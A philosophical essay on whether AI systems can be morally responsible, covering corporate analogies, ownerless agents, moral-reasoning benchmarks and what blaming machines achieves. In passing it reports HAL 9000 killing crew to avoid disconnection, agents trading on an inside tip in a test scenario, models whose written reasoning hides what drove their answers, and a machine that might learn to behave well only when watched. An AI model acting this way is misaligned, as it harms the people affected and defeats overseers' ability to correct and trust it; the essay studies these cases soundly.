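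Da Silva also thinks that requiring machines to be moral is too demanding. Such machines may be impossible to build, and doctors already misdiagnose and injure many patients. A program that made fewer mistakes would save lives even if it couldn't tell right from wrong, and regulators could withdraw it if it became dangerous. He adds that AI able to reason at all was still largely conceptual, a claim that was more plausible in 2022 than it is now. But List's rule would allow the program if somebody accepted liability for it, so the strength of da Silva's objection depends largely on what is wrong with that option.

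Da Silva thinks it is unfair to make somebody fully liable for what a machine did. List is worried about cases in which nobody is fully responsible, so full liability seems an odd solution. The law does sometimes make people liable without fault, as when a company's food makes its customers ill, but Da Silva knows of no example on the scale of a mistaken military strike.

He also argues that there is no obvious person to choose to answer for an AI system. The directors of a company control it and have agreed to answer for it. But if a diagnostic program keeps learning after its sale, its programmers may have lost contact with it, and the hospital may not notice every change. If the developer does agree to be liable, then a company is just taking responsibility for its product, and the comparison between companies and machines adds nothing.

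The complaint about fairness is much weaker when the liable party has agreed to be liable. A developer that doesn't want to be liable for its program can decide not to sell it, and one that sells it can add the cost of insurance to the price. Da Silva is probably right that this makes List's rule less original, but a regulator shouldn't reject the rule for that reason.

His own suggestion for medical AI is no-fault insurance, which would pay injured patients without making anyone liable. It would compensate them at least as well as List's rule, but it would not achieve a large part of what List wanted, which was for someone to have to answer for the injury.

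These objections are all about what regulators should demand, so they don't settle whether a machine that met List's three conditions would be to blame for the harm it caused.

### The people inside a company

A more basic objection is that a company can be responsible only because it contains people. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats institutions as morally responsible but assumes that AI systems cannot be, on the view that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members, who act voluntarily, as AI systems do not. After a ferry sinks, one of the company's directors can feel guilty and insist on new safety rules, but no part of a driverless taxi does this after the taxi hits someone.

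Guilt may matter less here than it seems. Suppose the taxi company's rules say that a practice is wrong if it endangers passengers, the passengers don't know about the danger, and the company could easily avoid it. Each of the three directors again thinks a different condition fails, so none of them thinks a certain practice is wrong. But a majority thinks each condition is met, so the company judges the practice to be wrong and stops it. The company has then acted for a moral reason without anyone feeling guilty.

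The directors, however, understood what they were voting on. They knew what it means for a passenger to be in danger and why that matters, and the procedure only combined their answers. So companies and machines may still differ in an important way, but the difference would be in understanding.

Suppose a company replaces its directors with AI systems, one at a time, and the AI systems vote on the same questions in the same way. If List's conditions are about what a company can do, the company should still be responsible after the last human director is replaced. Anyone who thinks it is no longer responsible must believe that the human directors contributed something besides their votes.

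Most people seem to see only a modest difference between companies and robots. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, analysed answers from 513 people in the United States who had read about Jarvis, a farm manager whose new fertiliser pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and either a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

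Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee in all four situations, and blamed the robot somewhat less in three of them. But whether Jarvis knew about the pollution made a much bigger difference than whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the employee did, even when they could choose the more cautious wording "had information".

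Oddly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, though the difference was statistically significant only when the robot knew. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that once there are victims, people want to find a human being who is really responsible. Their results come from a single story, and some participants may have imagined a very humanlike robot. A survey can't settle whether such a robot deserves blame, but this one suggests that ordinary people don't find the idea absurd.

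### Groups of people and machines

Many organisations may soon have both people and AI agents as members. Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* considers how this would affect an organisation's own responsibility. It starts with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite knowing the risk. Each of the many people involved may have been only slightly to blame, but Storrs-Fox thinks the British state was fully culpable, partly because it could understand moral matters through its members.

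He then imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents do much of the work of engineers, managers and safety inspectors. The remaining people would still give the company some moral understanding. But Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is culpable for an act only if it could have applied its moral understanding to that act. If an AI inspector approves a cracked part, another AI agent fits it to a plane, and no human is in a position to notice, then on his view the company might not be culpable for fitting the part.

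Storrs-Fox argues that the human staff may not form a group of their own, so the simpler option of blaming that group may not be available. A company's left-handed employees don't normally share goals or act together, and replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI agents would not change that.

The company may still be to blame for an earlier act. If it knew that cracked parts were a danger and decided to leave nobody on duty at night, it resembles a driver with epilepsy who knew he might have a seizure and drove anyway. The comparison is less convincing if the company replaced its inspectors one by one over ten years and each replacement seemed harmless at the time. Storrs-Fox wants regulators and managers to make sure people occupy the right positions, but he leaves the question of which positions those are to later work. He also thinks there will often be reason to let AI agents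 act only as members of such groups, so that there is a group to hold responsible for what they do.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) compares AI systems to the muscles, sinews and ligaments of an organisation, which increase what it can do while all the responsibility stays with people. List similarly compares a company's members to a woman's cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, which helps her to act but isn't responsible for what she does. He adds that even if another agent took over the cerebellum's job, her actions would still be hers. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that met all of List's conditions would not automatically be responsible for what its company did.

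### Machines without owners

List's licensing rule depends on somebody applying for the licence. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They propose that when nobody can find an owner, the law should sanction the agent itself.

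Their model is the arrest of ships. A ship can do serious damage while its owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies, so maritime law allows a claimant to sue the ship. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can sell it to pay the claim. This looks like the English deodand, except that the money goes to the claimant rather than the Crown.

An AI agent has no physical body that a court could seize as it would a ship, so Leibo and colleagues suggest that the agent should register and have capital or insurance to cover damage it might do. They compare this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with, which also limited how much the owner could lose. A court could take the agent's money or cancel its registration, after which others would refuse to deal with it. The agent might then copy itself and register the copy under a new name, much as the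 owners of a failed company sometimes start another to escape its debts. To prevent this, Leibo and colleagues suggest permanent identifiers and a record of which agent created which.

Leibo and colleagues consider requiring every agent to have a human owner or guardian, but think this requirement alone would fail when the owner died or hid. Registration has much the same weakness, because someone who wants to hide has little reason to register an agent. Leibo and colleagues propose that the companies providing the underlying AI models refuse to serve unregistered agents. That could work well for agents that depend on those companies, but not for an agent that runs a freely downloadable model on computers it rents.

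Leibo and colleagues differ from List about what responsibility is. List thinks a machine either meets the conditions for responsibility or doesn't, regardless of what people find convenient to say. Leibo and colleagues hold that there is nothing to discover about who is really a person, even morally, and that communities confer this status when it is useful. Like Bryson's definition of a moral agent, this view makes it hard to say that the people of Falaise were mistaken about the pig. But one can accept Leibo and colleagues' legal proposal without their philosophy. A court could empty an ownerless agent's account for the same reason it sells a ship, without anyone having to think the agent was to blame.

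## Whether AI systems can understand moral reasons

Much of the dispute about machines is over whether a machine could know why it matters if passengers drown, as the directors of a ferry company do. List and Williams both require something like this knowledge of a responsible agent. Even Sparrow, whose main concern is suffering, excuses child soldiers because they do not fully understand what they are doing.

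When we blame people, we usually assume that they had a good reason not to do what they did, and that they could have seen this reason and acted on it. Reasons-responsiveness therefore involves two abilities, and someone can lack either. A man who is terrified of lifts may see that he should go up to the tenth floor, where his daughter is ill, and still be unable to enter one. A small child who pulls the cat's tail could easily stop, but does not see why she should. Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for seeing reasons than for acting on them. For the second ability, they require only that an agent be capable of acting on some good reason to do otherwise. A stricter requirement would excuse weak-willed people, who often see what they ought to do and don't do it.

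Courtenage (2023) adds in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that a responsible agent must have the concept of harm and be able to recognize the effect of its act as harmful.

### People who know the rules but seem unmoved

Psychopaths are the usual test case, because many of them can say that stealing and killing are wrong but don't seem to care. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals about acts such as hitting another child and talking in class. Most people, including young children, think a teacher's permission would make it fine to talk but not to hit. Blair's patients didn't make this distinction, which suggested that they had learned the rules without grasping what makes some of them moral.

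But they had said that everything would still be wrong, so they may just have been trying to make a good impression. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a similar test, designed so that this tactic would not help, and the prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

So it is unclear which ability psychopaths lack. Perhaps a psychopath is like a colour-blind driver who has learned that the top light means stop. The psychopath gives the right answers but cannot see what other people see, which would give Fischer and Ravizza grounds to exempt him. Or perhaps he sees the moral reason and ignores it, and is more like an ordinary bad person. Attributionists can blame him either way, because if he knows that his victim is in agony and doesn't treat this as a reason to stop, he shows contempt for her, even if he could never have seen things differently.

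A chatbot that can explain why murder is wrong may resemble a psychopath who can do the same, but the psychopath has aims of his own and knows what it is like to be hurt, and it is disputed whether either is true of a chatbot. Training might also make a chatbot behave well even though it grasps none of the reasons for doing so. It would then be safer than a psychopath but no more responsible.

### Judgement without a rule book

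In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons. They wanted objections that better engineering could not remove, and both of the objections they chose are about moral reasons. Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), John Danaher's blog, sets out one of them like this, in slightly different words:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement can be reduced to a complete list of principles.
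2. Moral judgement cannot be reduced to such a list.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser mostly defend premise 2. They rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however carefully we wrote a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. A rule against lying needs an exception for a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, another for surprise parties, and so on. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement involves general principles at all.

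Danaher thinks both premises are uncertain. Against premise 1, he pointed out in 2015 that a machine might work out moral principles for itself from many examples, or that engineers might copy a human brain in silicon. The success of language models has made his objection much stronger. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that until recently many people thought a machine could acquire moral understanding only by being programmed with a moral theory, learning values from people's choices, or going through something like human moral learning. But training on huge amounts of text, followed by instruction and human feedback, was enough to produce at least some kind of moral reasoning.

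One could reply that a language model still follows a program, with billions of numbers in place of a list of principles. But on that reading, "codifying" moral judgement means having some procedure that produces it, and McDowell's argument doesn't show that no such procedure exists. The human brain may follow one too. Premise 1 is plausible if any procedure counts as a list of principles, but McDowell supports premise 2 only if the list has to be one that somebody could write down and apply.

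In the other argument, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser grant that a machine might one day make decisions as good as a human soldier's, but object that it would not make them for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group and joins the army when his country is justly at war with them. He kills only legitimate targets, but we would be uneasy about sending him. They also imagine a sociopath who obeys the rules of war although moral considerations mean nothing to him, and they think an autonomous weapon would be like this soldier. Acting for a reason requires, on one theory, something like a belief about what counts in favour of the act and, on another, that the reason strike the agent as important. They hold that a machine can meet neither requirement.

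Much of the response has been about whether armies should use such weapons. Danaher compares a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that has no moral judgement and does so 5% of the time. It is hard to see why civilians should prefer the soldier. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), Simpson also considers the case against deployment unsound. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that other considerations, such as fewer mistakes, could outweigh their objection.

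But we could decide to use the machine and still agree that it acts for no reasons, in which case it would be as blameless as a landmine. Responsibility depends on whether a machine can have anything like a belief about what counts in favour of an act. Sparrow assumed that the bomber in his example had beliefs and values. If it represents the soldiers as surrendering, and this representation could have stopped it from bombing them, anyone who denies that it acts for a reason has to say what more it would need. If they answer that it would need to be conscious, or to care, they are relying on a claim like Véliz's that moral knowledge requires feeling, and the argument about reasons adds little to that claim.

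### What HAL would need

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills one astronaut and three hibernating crew members after learning that its human colleagues may disconnect it. In *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether this was murder. The MIT Press later republished the paper as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020).

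Dennett starts from the legal idea of *mens rea*, a guilty mind. A killer can have one by acting with a certain purpose or belief, or by being negligent, without feeling anything. The law does not excuse murderers for lacking emotion, and Dennett thinks that Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could be guilty of murder.

He also thinks that Deep Blue, the chess computer that won a game against world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, already had simple versions of beliefs and desires. Deep Blue, not its programmers, found the winning moves, so it deserved the credit for beating Kasparov. But it could hardly deserve blame, because it could only play chess and could not even think of cheating.

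To be culpable, a machine would need beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. Deep Blue could not notice a bad habit in its own play and decide to correct it, but HAL remarks that it cannot rid itself of certain suspicions about the mission.

Dennett says the machine would also have to know enough about human life to have some understanding of people or empathy with them. He requires very little of this, because we blame plenty of people who are bad at imagining other people's lives. He points out that we don't excuse sexist men on the grounds that they can't see women as people.

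Finally, it would have to be able to think for itself, which Dennett explains as being "moved by reasons", so that new evidence or a good argument could change its mind. He introduces this condition when he asks whether HAL's training was more like education or brainwashing.

Dennett stops short of calling HAL guilty. HAL might have suffered something like an emotional breakdown. Or, if it did not know that disconnection was reversible, it might have acted in self-defence, and Dennett suggests that we might then blame its trainers for not telling it. A plea of self-defence would be pointless for a landmine, so making one for HAL already treats it as something that could be guilty.

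In 1997 Dennett thought a machine would acquire its knowledge of human life through years of learning with a body. He estimated that programming this knowledge by hand would take hundreds of "person-centuries", and he put his hopes in Cog, a humanoid robot that MIT was building. Language models have since learned a great deal about human life from text, without a body. This doesn't refute his account, because he thought a body was necessary in practice, not in principle. Language models can also comment on their own mistakes, although talking about one's beliefs is not quite the same as having beliefs about them. It is less clear that they are moved by reasons.

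### A machine one could resent

Strawson's essay suggests a more demanding standard. He thought responsibility depends on our relationships with one another, in which we resent ill will and are grateful for kindness. In 2021 two philosophers applied his account to AI. They argued that a responsible agent must be able to feel attitudes like resentment, to see other people's resentment as a demand for better treatment, and to respond to that demand. On this view, psychopaths are exempt from responsibility because they lack the empathy most people have.

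The same philosophers distinguish weak AI, which may imitate human behaviour perfectly but has no will or inner life, from strong AI, which behaves just as we do and has an inner life. They conclude that weak AI is never morally responsible, but that strong AI with the right emotions could be. One of their examples is Winston, an AI assistant in Dan Brown's novel *Origin* (2017), who arranges his employer's murder because it will get the most publicity for the employer's announcement. Winston is an excellent planner but lacks empathy, so on their view he would be exempt from moral responsibility.

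The distinction leaves out a machine like Spock, which has its own aims and understands moral reasons well but has no emotions. Dennett could find such a machine guilty, whereas the Strawsonian account would exempt it. It seems odd to resent something that could never feel guilty or resent us in return, but resentment belongs mainly to accountability. If the machine understood that its plan would kill someone and went ahead to save money, we might still call it ruthless.

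The account also does not easily explain why the missing capacities matter. It exempts those who lack the capacities that are statistically ordinary in the moral community. One might object that if weak AI came to take part in most moral decisions, its limited capacities would become the ordinary ones. The two philosophers reply that we would not start blaming three-year-olds for murder if most people were three or younger. This is surely right, but it suggests that three-year-olds are exempt because of what they cannot understand rather than because they are unusual.

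Telling strong AI from weak AI is also a practical problem. The two philosophers note that we cannot directly observe other people's minds either, and they recommend the standard that researchers use for octopuses, which is to credit an animal with a human-like capacity only when nothing else would explain its behaviour. This standard is sensible for octopuses, which do not learn from human writing. But the text a language model learned from can nearly always explain its apologies and its descriptions of distress, so evidence of a human-like capacity would have to come from somewhere else.

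### How well language models reason about morality

Researchers have started to test how language models handle moral reasons. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote a marking scheme for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas, listing points that a good answer should cover, such as who would be affected. An automated judge used these schemes to mark language models' answers. To check that the schemes did not favour one conclusion, experts wrote good answers on opposite sides of 30 dilemmas, and the two sets averaged similar scores, 0.53 and 0.55.

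The models' answers covered only about 60 to 75% of what the experts had listed. Zhu and Lazar think this comparison is unfair, because writing an answer means choosing among points that a marking scheme is meant to list in full. They therefore asked models to write marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas, and had the same automated judge check how much of the experts' schemes the models' schemes covered.

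| Model | Coverage by the model's own scheme (%) | Score of the model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. They also found faults in the experts' schemes. For example, 44% of the criteria were less general than the benchmark's own instructions required, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

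The table also gives a reason for caution. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered more of the experts' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its answers were far worse. Perhaps the small model knows just as much about ethics, but it may simply be easy to list sensible considerations. Zhu and Lazar accept that organising considerations into a good argument is a different ability from listing them. A student who lists everything relevant to a case but gives a muddled answer shows some knowledge of ethics, but not much judgement.

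### When only the wording changes

An agent that responds to moral reasons should not change its verdict when the reasons stay the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers made small changes to the wording, changed the point of view, or added persuasive cues, such as a hint that other people agreed with the writer. The models gave 129,156 verdicts in total. In 37.9% of the disputes, the verdict stayed the same after small changes to the wording but flipped when the point of view changed.

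Whether a man was wrong to miss his sister's wedding doesn't depend on who tells the story. His own account may deserve more suspicion, since people tend to leave out what makes them look bad, but that seems unlikely to justify a different verdict in more than a third of cases. The newest of the four models dates from April 2025, so current models may do better.

AI agents can be just as unstable when they act. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses a well-known scenario in which an AI agent trading shares receives an inside tip that it should not use. The researchers reworded the scenario and made other changes, such as renaming the agent's software tools, which has no bearing on whether insider trading is wrong. Across the versions, the rate of violations varied by 70.7 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.1, 71.3 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 48.7 for Qwen3 235B.

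Some other models never broke the rules in any version. They may have understood why this was wrong, or they may have learned to refuse this particular scenario. Every version kept the same basic story, so we cannot tell which from this experiment.

People are not perfectly consistent either. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several features of a situation that shift human moral judgements, including how the outcome is described. In a 1996 study, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill found that people were more likely to approve of a choice described as saving some people than of the same choice described as killing others. We don't conclude that these people cannot understand moral reasons. To know whether models are much less consistent than people, we would have to give people the same rewritten disputes.

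Some tests may also make models look more consistent than they are. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns that a model can give consistent answers when a question is paraphrased or reformatted, but change its moral stance depending on whether the wording is positive or negative. It also finds that language models used as judges tend to turn hedged answers into definite verdicts, so any result that depends on an automated judge calls for caution.

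### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model could consistently give excellent moral reasons without acting on any of them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) calls one version of this "moral ventriloquism". Models often appeal to universal principles, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg placed at the highest stage of moral development, but they may have learned to talk this way in training without having any underlying beliefs that match.

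The best-known evidence comes from questions mostly unrelated to morality. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

People also misreport their reasons. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. When asked why, they talked about the quality, and nearly all of them denied that position had affected their choice. But we can often check people's stated reasons against what they do over many years, and most people who say they stopped the car because a man was lying in the road are telling the truth.

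Researchers can also look inside a model. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that MoReBench and similar tests assess moral reasoning only from the outside. Its approach is to read the model's internal states and intervene on them. Suppose researchers found the state that represented the man in the lane as someone who could be hurt. If switching it off made the taxi drive on, and switching it back on made the taxi stop, they would have good evidence that this consideration affected what the taxi did.

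### Results that could change someone's mind

How much these results matter depends on what we mean by understanding. If it means being moved by reasons, as Dennett's account suggests, then failures like those in the insider-trading experiment are evidence that the models involved don't understand moral reasons. The best evidence that a model does understand them would come from dilemmas unlike anything in its training. Researchers could test whether the model acted differently when they changed one morally important fact, and acted the same when they changed many unimportant details. If it passed, and the reasons it gave were the ones driving its behaviour, someone who shared Dennett's view should accept that it understood at least some moral reasons. If new models kept failing, the same person should conclude that they had learned to talk about morality without being guided by it.

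No such result would persuade Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who already grant that a machine's decisions might be as good as a person's. It also wouldn't satisfy a Strawsonian who insists on emotions. Changing their minds would take evidence that the machine felt something, or an argument that an agent that feels nothing can still be moved by a reason. But they cannot cite the mistakes of present models as grounds for denying that machines understand moral reasons, since they would deny it even if the models made none.

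## What blaming an AI system achieves

Someone who is certain that machines cannot understand moral reasons might still see a point in blaming them. Altehenger and Menges argue that there is one, and they do so without claiming that any AI system is blameworthy. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Blaming people has several good effects.
2. If blaming things of another kind would have enough of these effects, we have some reason to blame those things too.
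3. Blaming AI systems would have enough of them.
4. Therefore, we have some reason to blame AI systems.

On this account, blame can take many forms, including open anger, silent resentment and calmly unfriending someone on social media. The argument covers only AI systems that are intentional agents, so it does not support blaming machines such as parking meters.

Premise 2 can seem too generous, because it seems to imply that we have a reason to blame an innocent man if doing so might calm a frightened town. Altehenger and Menges could reply that this is a reason, but that the injustice to him easily outweighs it. That reply is fair, though it shows that saying we have "some reason" to blame someone is a weak claim. Premise 3 is more interesting, and it depends on what blame is for.

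### What blame is for

Some people think blame helps give the guilty what they deserve. Altehenger and Menges set this purpose aside because they doubt that blame can harm a machine and don't think harming the guilty is good. People who want someone to suffer for a crash, as in Danaher's retribution gap, will get little satisfaction from blaming the car.

Blame can also be a protest. Suppose a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. Altehenger and Menges say pedestrians can stand up for themselves by protesting these priorities, whether or not the car understands. People protest dictators who will never hear about it and slaveholders who died long ago. The philosopher Matt Talbert, whom they cite, thinks such protest is mostly for the protester and others who have suffered in the same way.

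But according to *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024), philosophers who treat blame as protest think it challenges a moral claim implicit in what somebody did, such as the claim that the victim doesn't matter. A slaveholder's conduct clearly implied that. If engineers designed the car to prioritize speed over safety, they made the claim, and the pedestrians should protest against the company. If the car learned these priorities by itself, a protest against the car makes more sense, provided it literally has priorities.

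Blame also serves to signal our values. If someone tells a racist joke about a colleague, an angry reply shows the victim that she has support and shows everyone else what the person replying cares about. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. Diners who blamed it would send much the same signals even if the robot learned nothing. Altehenger and Menges expect this purpose to become more important as machines take over people's jobs.

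The signal would probably be weaker, though. Altehenger and Menges say that blame is informative because it is often a quick reaction that is hard to fake, and because it can be risky, since the colleague who told the joke may never speak to you again. Nobody risks much by telling off a robot, so a diner who walks out or argues with the owner shows more commitment.

Blame can start a moral conversation too. If you tell a friend that her joke was cruel, she can explain herself, learn how it felt and ask you to forgive her. In 2024, Altehenger and Menges doubted that anyone could have this kind of conversation with an AI system. They said that even language models such as ChatGPT could not explain or justify how they reached their decisions. Newer models give fluent explanations, but these can still leave out what produced the answer.

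Altehenger and Menges think blaming a machine can still serve this purpose, because people can talk to one another about what it did. Germans still discuss what the Nazis did, although the dead can't answer, and these conversations help the living to recognise moral reasons. But part of what people learn from them is that ordinary people joined in and could have refused. A conversation about the car would more likely be about what happens when a company rewards speed, and people could discuss that just as well without blaming the car.

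Finally, blame helps us manage relationships. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that to blame someone is, roughly, to recognise that they have damaged a relationship and change one's attitudes accordingly. Altehenger and Menges borrow an example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, in which the butler, Stevens, thinks it especially important to plan the staff's work with great care. If he became careless about it, his employer might give the job to someone else.

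Altehenger and Menges then replace him with an AI system that its users have trained to put the staff plan first. It starts to prioritize searching the internet for bargains, and the household suffers quarrels and needless dismissals. The users stop relying on it and order a new one. Altehenger and Menges count this as blame, and point out that people also revise their relationships with charities and pets, so the other party needn't be human.

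But the employer would also give the job to someone else if Stevens fell ill, and that wouldn't be blame. Households replace unreliable boilers without blaming them. Altehenger and Menges say the difference is that the system had the wrong priorities, which a boiler can't have. If Stevens is at fault because he stopped caring, whether the system is at fault in the same way may depend on whether it ever cared.

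### Blame or repair

Blaming people can make them behave better. Altehenger and Menges describe two ways blame might do the same for machines. A machine could register complaints and pass them to a human supervisor, who would decide whether they were fair and, if so, change its priorities. Or engineers could train it on many examples of blame, after which it would adjust its behaviour whenever people blamed it.

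They expect technical difficulties but see no obstacle in principle, and they think machines might even respond to blame better than people do. Once a machine had learned its lesson, it wouldn't give in to temptation, and engineers could build it not to respond by blaming someone else.

If a supervisor changes the settings after a complaint, the complaint has persuaded the supervisor to repair the machine, just as a complaint about a rattling door might persuade someone to fix the door. Goetze's comparison between retraining a system and retraining a dangerous dog overstates the similarity in this case, because a dog notices when someone scolds it and the system does not.

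A machine that learned directly from blame would be more like a person, but it could learn what people blame without learning why. Gogoshin thinks this is already a problem with blaming human beings, who may keep to the speed limit to avoid a penalty rather than to avoid hurting anyone. A machine might learn only how to avoid blame. People can't blame a machine for something they never find out about, so it could then act like Tesber, the taxi that ran a man over because nobody was watching.

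Blame may be a poor way to train machines for another reason. Stuart and Kneer found that participants blamed the farm robot less when people fell ill, and they warn that a robot trained on such feedback might come to prefer situations where it knowingly runs a higher risk of harming people.

We can sometimes tell blame from repair by asking whether the system responded to the reason for the complaint. Suppose a delivery robot blocks a ramp, and a woman in a wheelchair tells it that she couldn't get into her house. If an engineer adds ramps to a list of places where the robot may not stop, the engineer has repaired it. If the complaint alone leads the robot to keep clear of ramps, and also of fire exits and narrow pavements that nobody mentioned, it seems to have responded to the reason, which is much closer to what happens when blame works on a person. Chatbots can do something similar within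 a conversation, but the next user will meet an unchanged chatbot unless the system stores what it was told or its makers train it further.

### Useful blame and fitting blame

None of these benefits would make a machine blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges say that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy, and they don't try to settle whether an AI system could be.

More surprisingly, they suggest that we might be justified in blaming machines even if no machine is ever blameworthy. Blaming the innocent is normally wrong because it hurts people who don't deserve it. This objection doesn't apply to machines if blame can't hurt them.

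Blame can be mistaken as well as unfair. If we call a driver ruthless and he isn't, we have said something false, whether or not he minds, and the same is true of a car. It may also be hard to blame something sincerely if you don't believe it is blameworthy, just as it is hard to become angry with a stranger because a friend has offered you £50. If people only pretended to blame the car, others would learn less about their values, so blaming it would be less useful.

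Altehenger and Menges could reply that some kinds of blame, such as no longer relying on the car, don't require a false judgement. But this is the kind of blame most like replacing a faulty boiler.

Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine may distract people from the designer or company that is really at fault, and that this will sometimes be a good reason not to blame it. In other cases, they say, no human will be at fault, or the culprit will be absent when somebody needs to respond. The designer of the robot waiter, for example, is unlikely to be in the restaurant. Altehenger and Menges think that rebuking the machine may sometimes be the only way to show solidarity with a victim, but it is hard to imagine many such cases. In the restaurant, the other diners could tell the customer that what happened was disgraceful and go with her to find the manager.

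### Whether blame is worth extending

Altehenger and Menges assume that blame does enough good among people to be worth extending to machines. Gogoshin is much more critical of blame. Many writers on responsibility gaps worry that AI will damage the practice of holding people responsible. Gogoshin assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame, and that such gaps therefore exist, but argues that the practice was already badly flawed and that AI doesn't threaten the benefits people want from it.

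According to Gogoshin, the main goals of blame are to get people to behave responsibly, and so do less harm, and to get wrongdoers to put things right. Blame can get in the way of both. Gogoshin cites work by Hanna Pickard suggesting that blame makes it harder for people who misuse drugs to change. Wrongdoers who are poor may also be unable to make amends, and then others blame them for that too.

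Gogoshin takes an example of a better approach from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Waller says that in its early years, Toyota fired workers who made mistakes on the assembly line. Workers hid small problems until they became big ones, and the cars were notoriously bad. The company then stopped blaming individuals and treated each reported mistake as useful information about how the factory worked, and its cars became known for their quality. Waller says that errors in air traffic control also fell sharply after a similar change.

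If this is right, we can make driverless taxis safer without finding a culprit, human or otherwise. But most of Toyota's workers were presumably trying to build good cars. A company that sends its taxis out at night knowing that their cameras fail after dark hasn't made an honest mistake, and promising not to blame it may not make it more open. Gogoshin doesn't want such companies to get away with this. Gogoshin considers the people behind AI, and what they want from it, a bigger moral concern than how hard the machines are to control, and holds that societies can pursue justice without retribution.

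Some of the damage that Gogoshin describes depends on how blame feels, and a machine without feelings wouldn't be ashamed or discouraged. But blame can also enforce bad norms. If racist customers blamed the robot waiter for treating everyone equally, and it learned from blame, it might start serving white customers first.

### Whom people blame in experiments

People are willing to blame machines, and several experiments have measured how much. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha ran two online experiments with about 200 Americans in each. Participants read eight bail cases adapted from the records of real defendants in Florida. In one experiment, a judge took advice from either an AI program or another human judge. In the other, the program or a human judge made the decision. Participants then rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker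 on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

Participants blamed the AI program about as much as the human. But they agreed less with statements about blame and liability than with any others, whoever had made the decision, so the similarity partly reflects an equal reluctance to blame either. They agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify itself, and they expected this of an AI judge as much as of a human one. They did distinguish between people and machines in the work itself. For example, they agreed more strongly that protecting a defendant's rights was the judge's task when the judge was human.

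In Stuart and Kneer's study of the farm manager Jarvis, each participant read one of twelve versions of the story and answered on seven-point scales. What Jarvis knew had a much larger effect on blame (partial eta squared of 0.219) than what kind of agent Jarvis was (0.038). On average, participants said that a robot told about the pollution knew it would pollute the water, but not that it wanted to. Tesber's defenders describe the taxi in roughly the same way, saying it knew it would hit the man but didn't want to hurt him.

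Stuart and Kneer also suggest explanations for why people blamed the robot less when someone fell ill, two of which involve the purposes of blame. People may blame a robot after a near miss to teach it, but after real harm look for the human whose behaviour most needs to change. Or they may want to make an example of someone, and think that unplugging one robot wouldn't deter other robots. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

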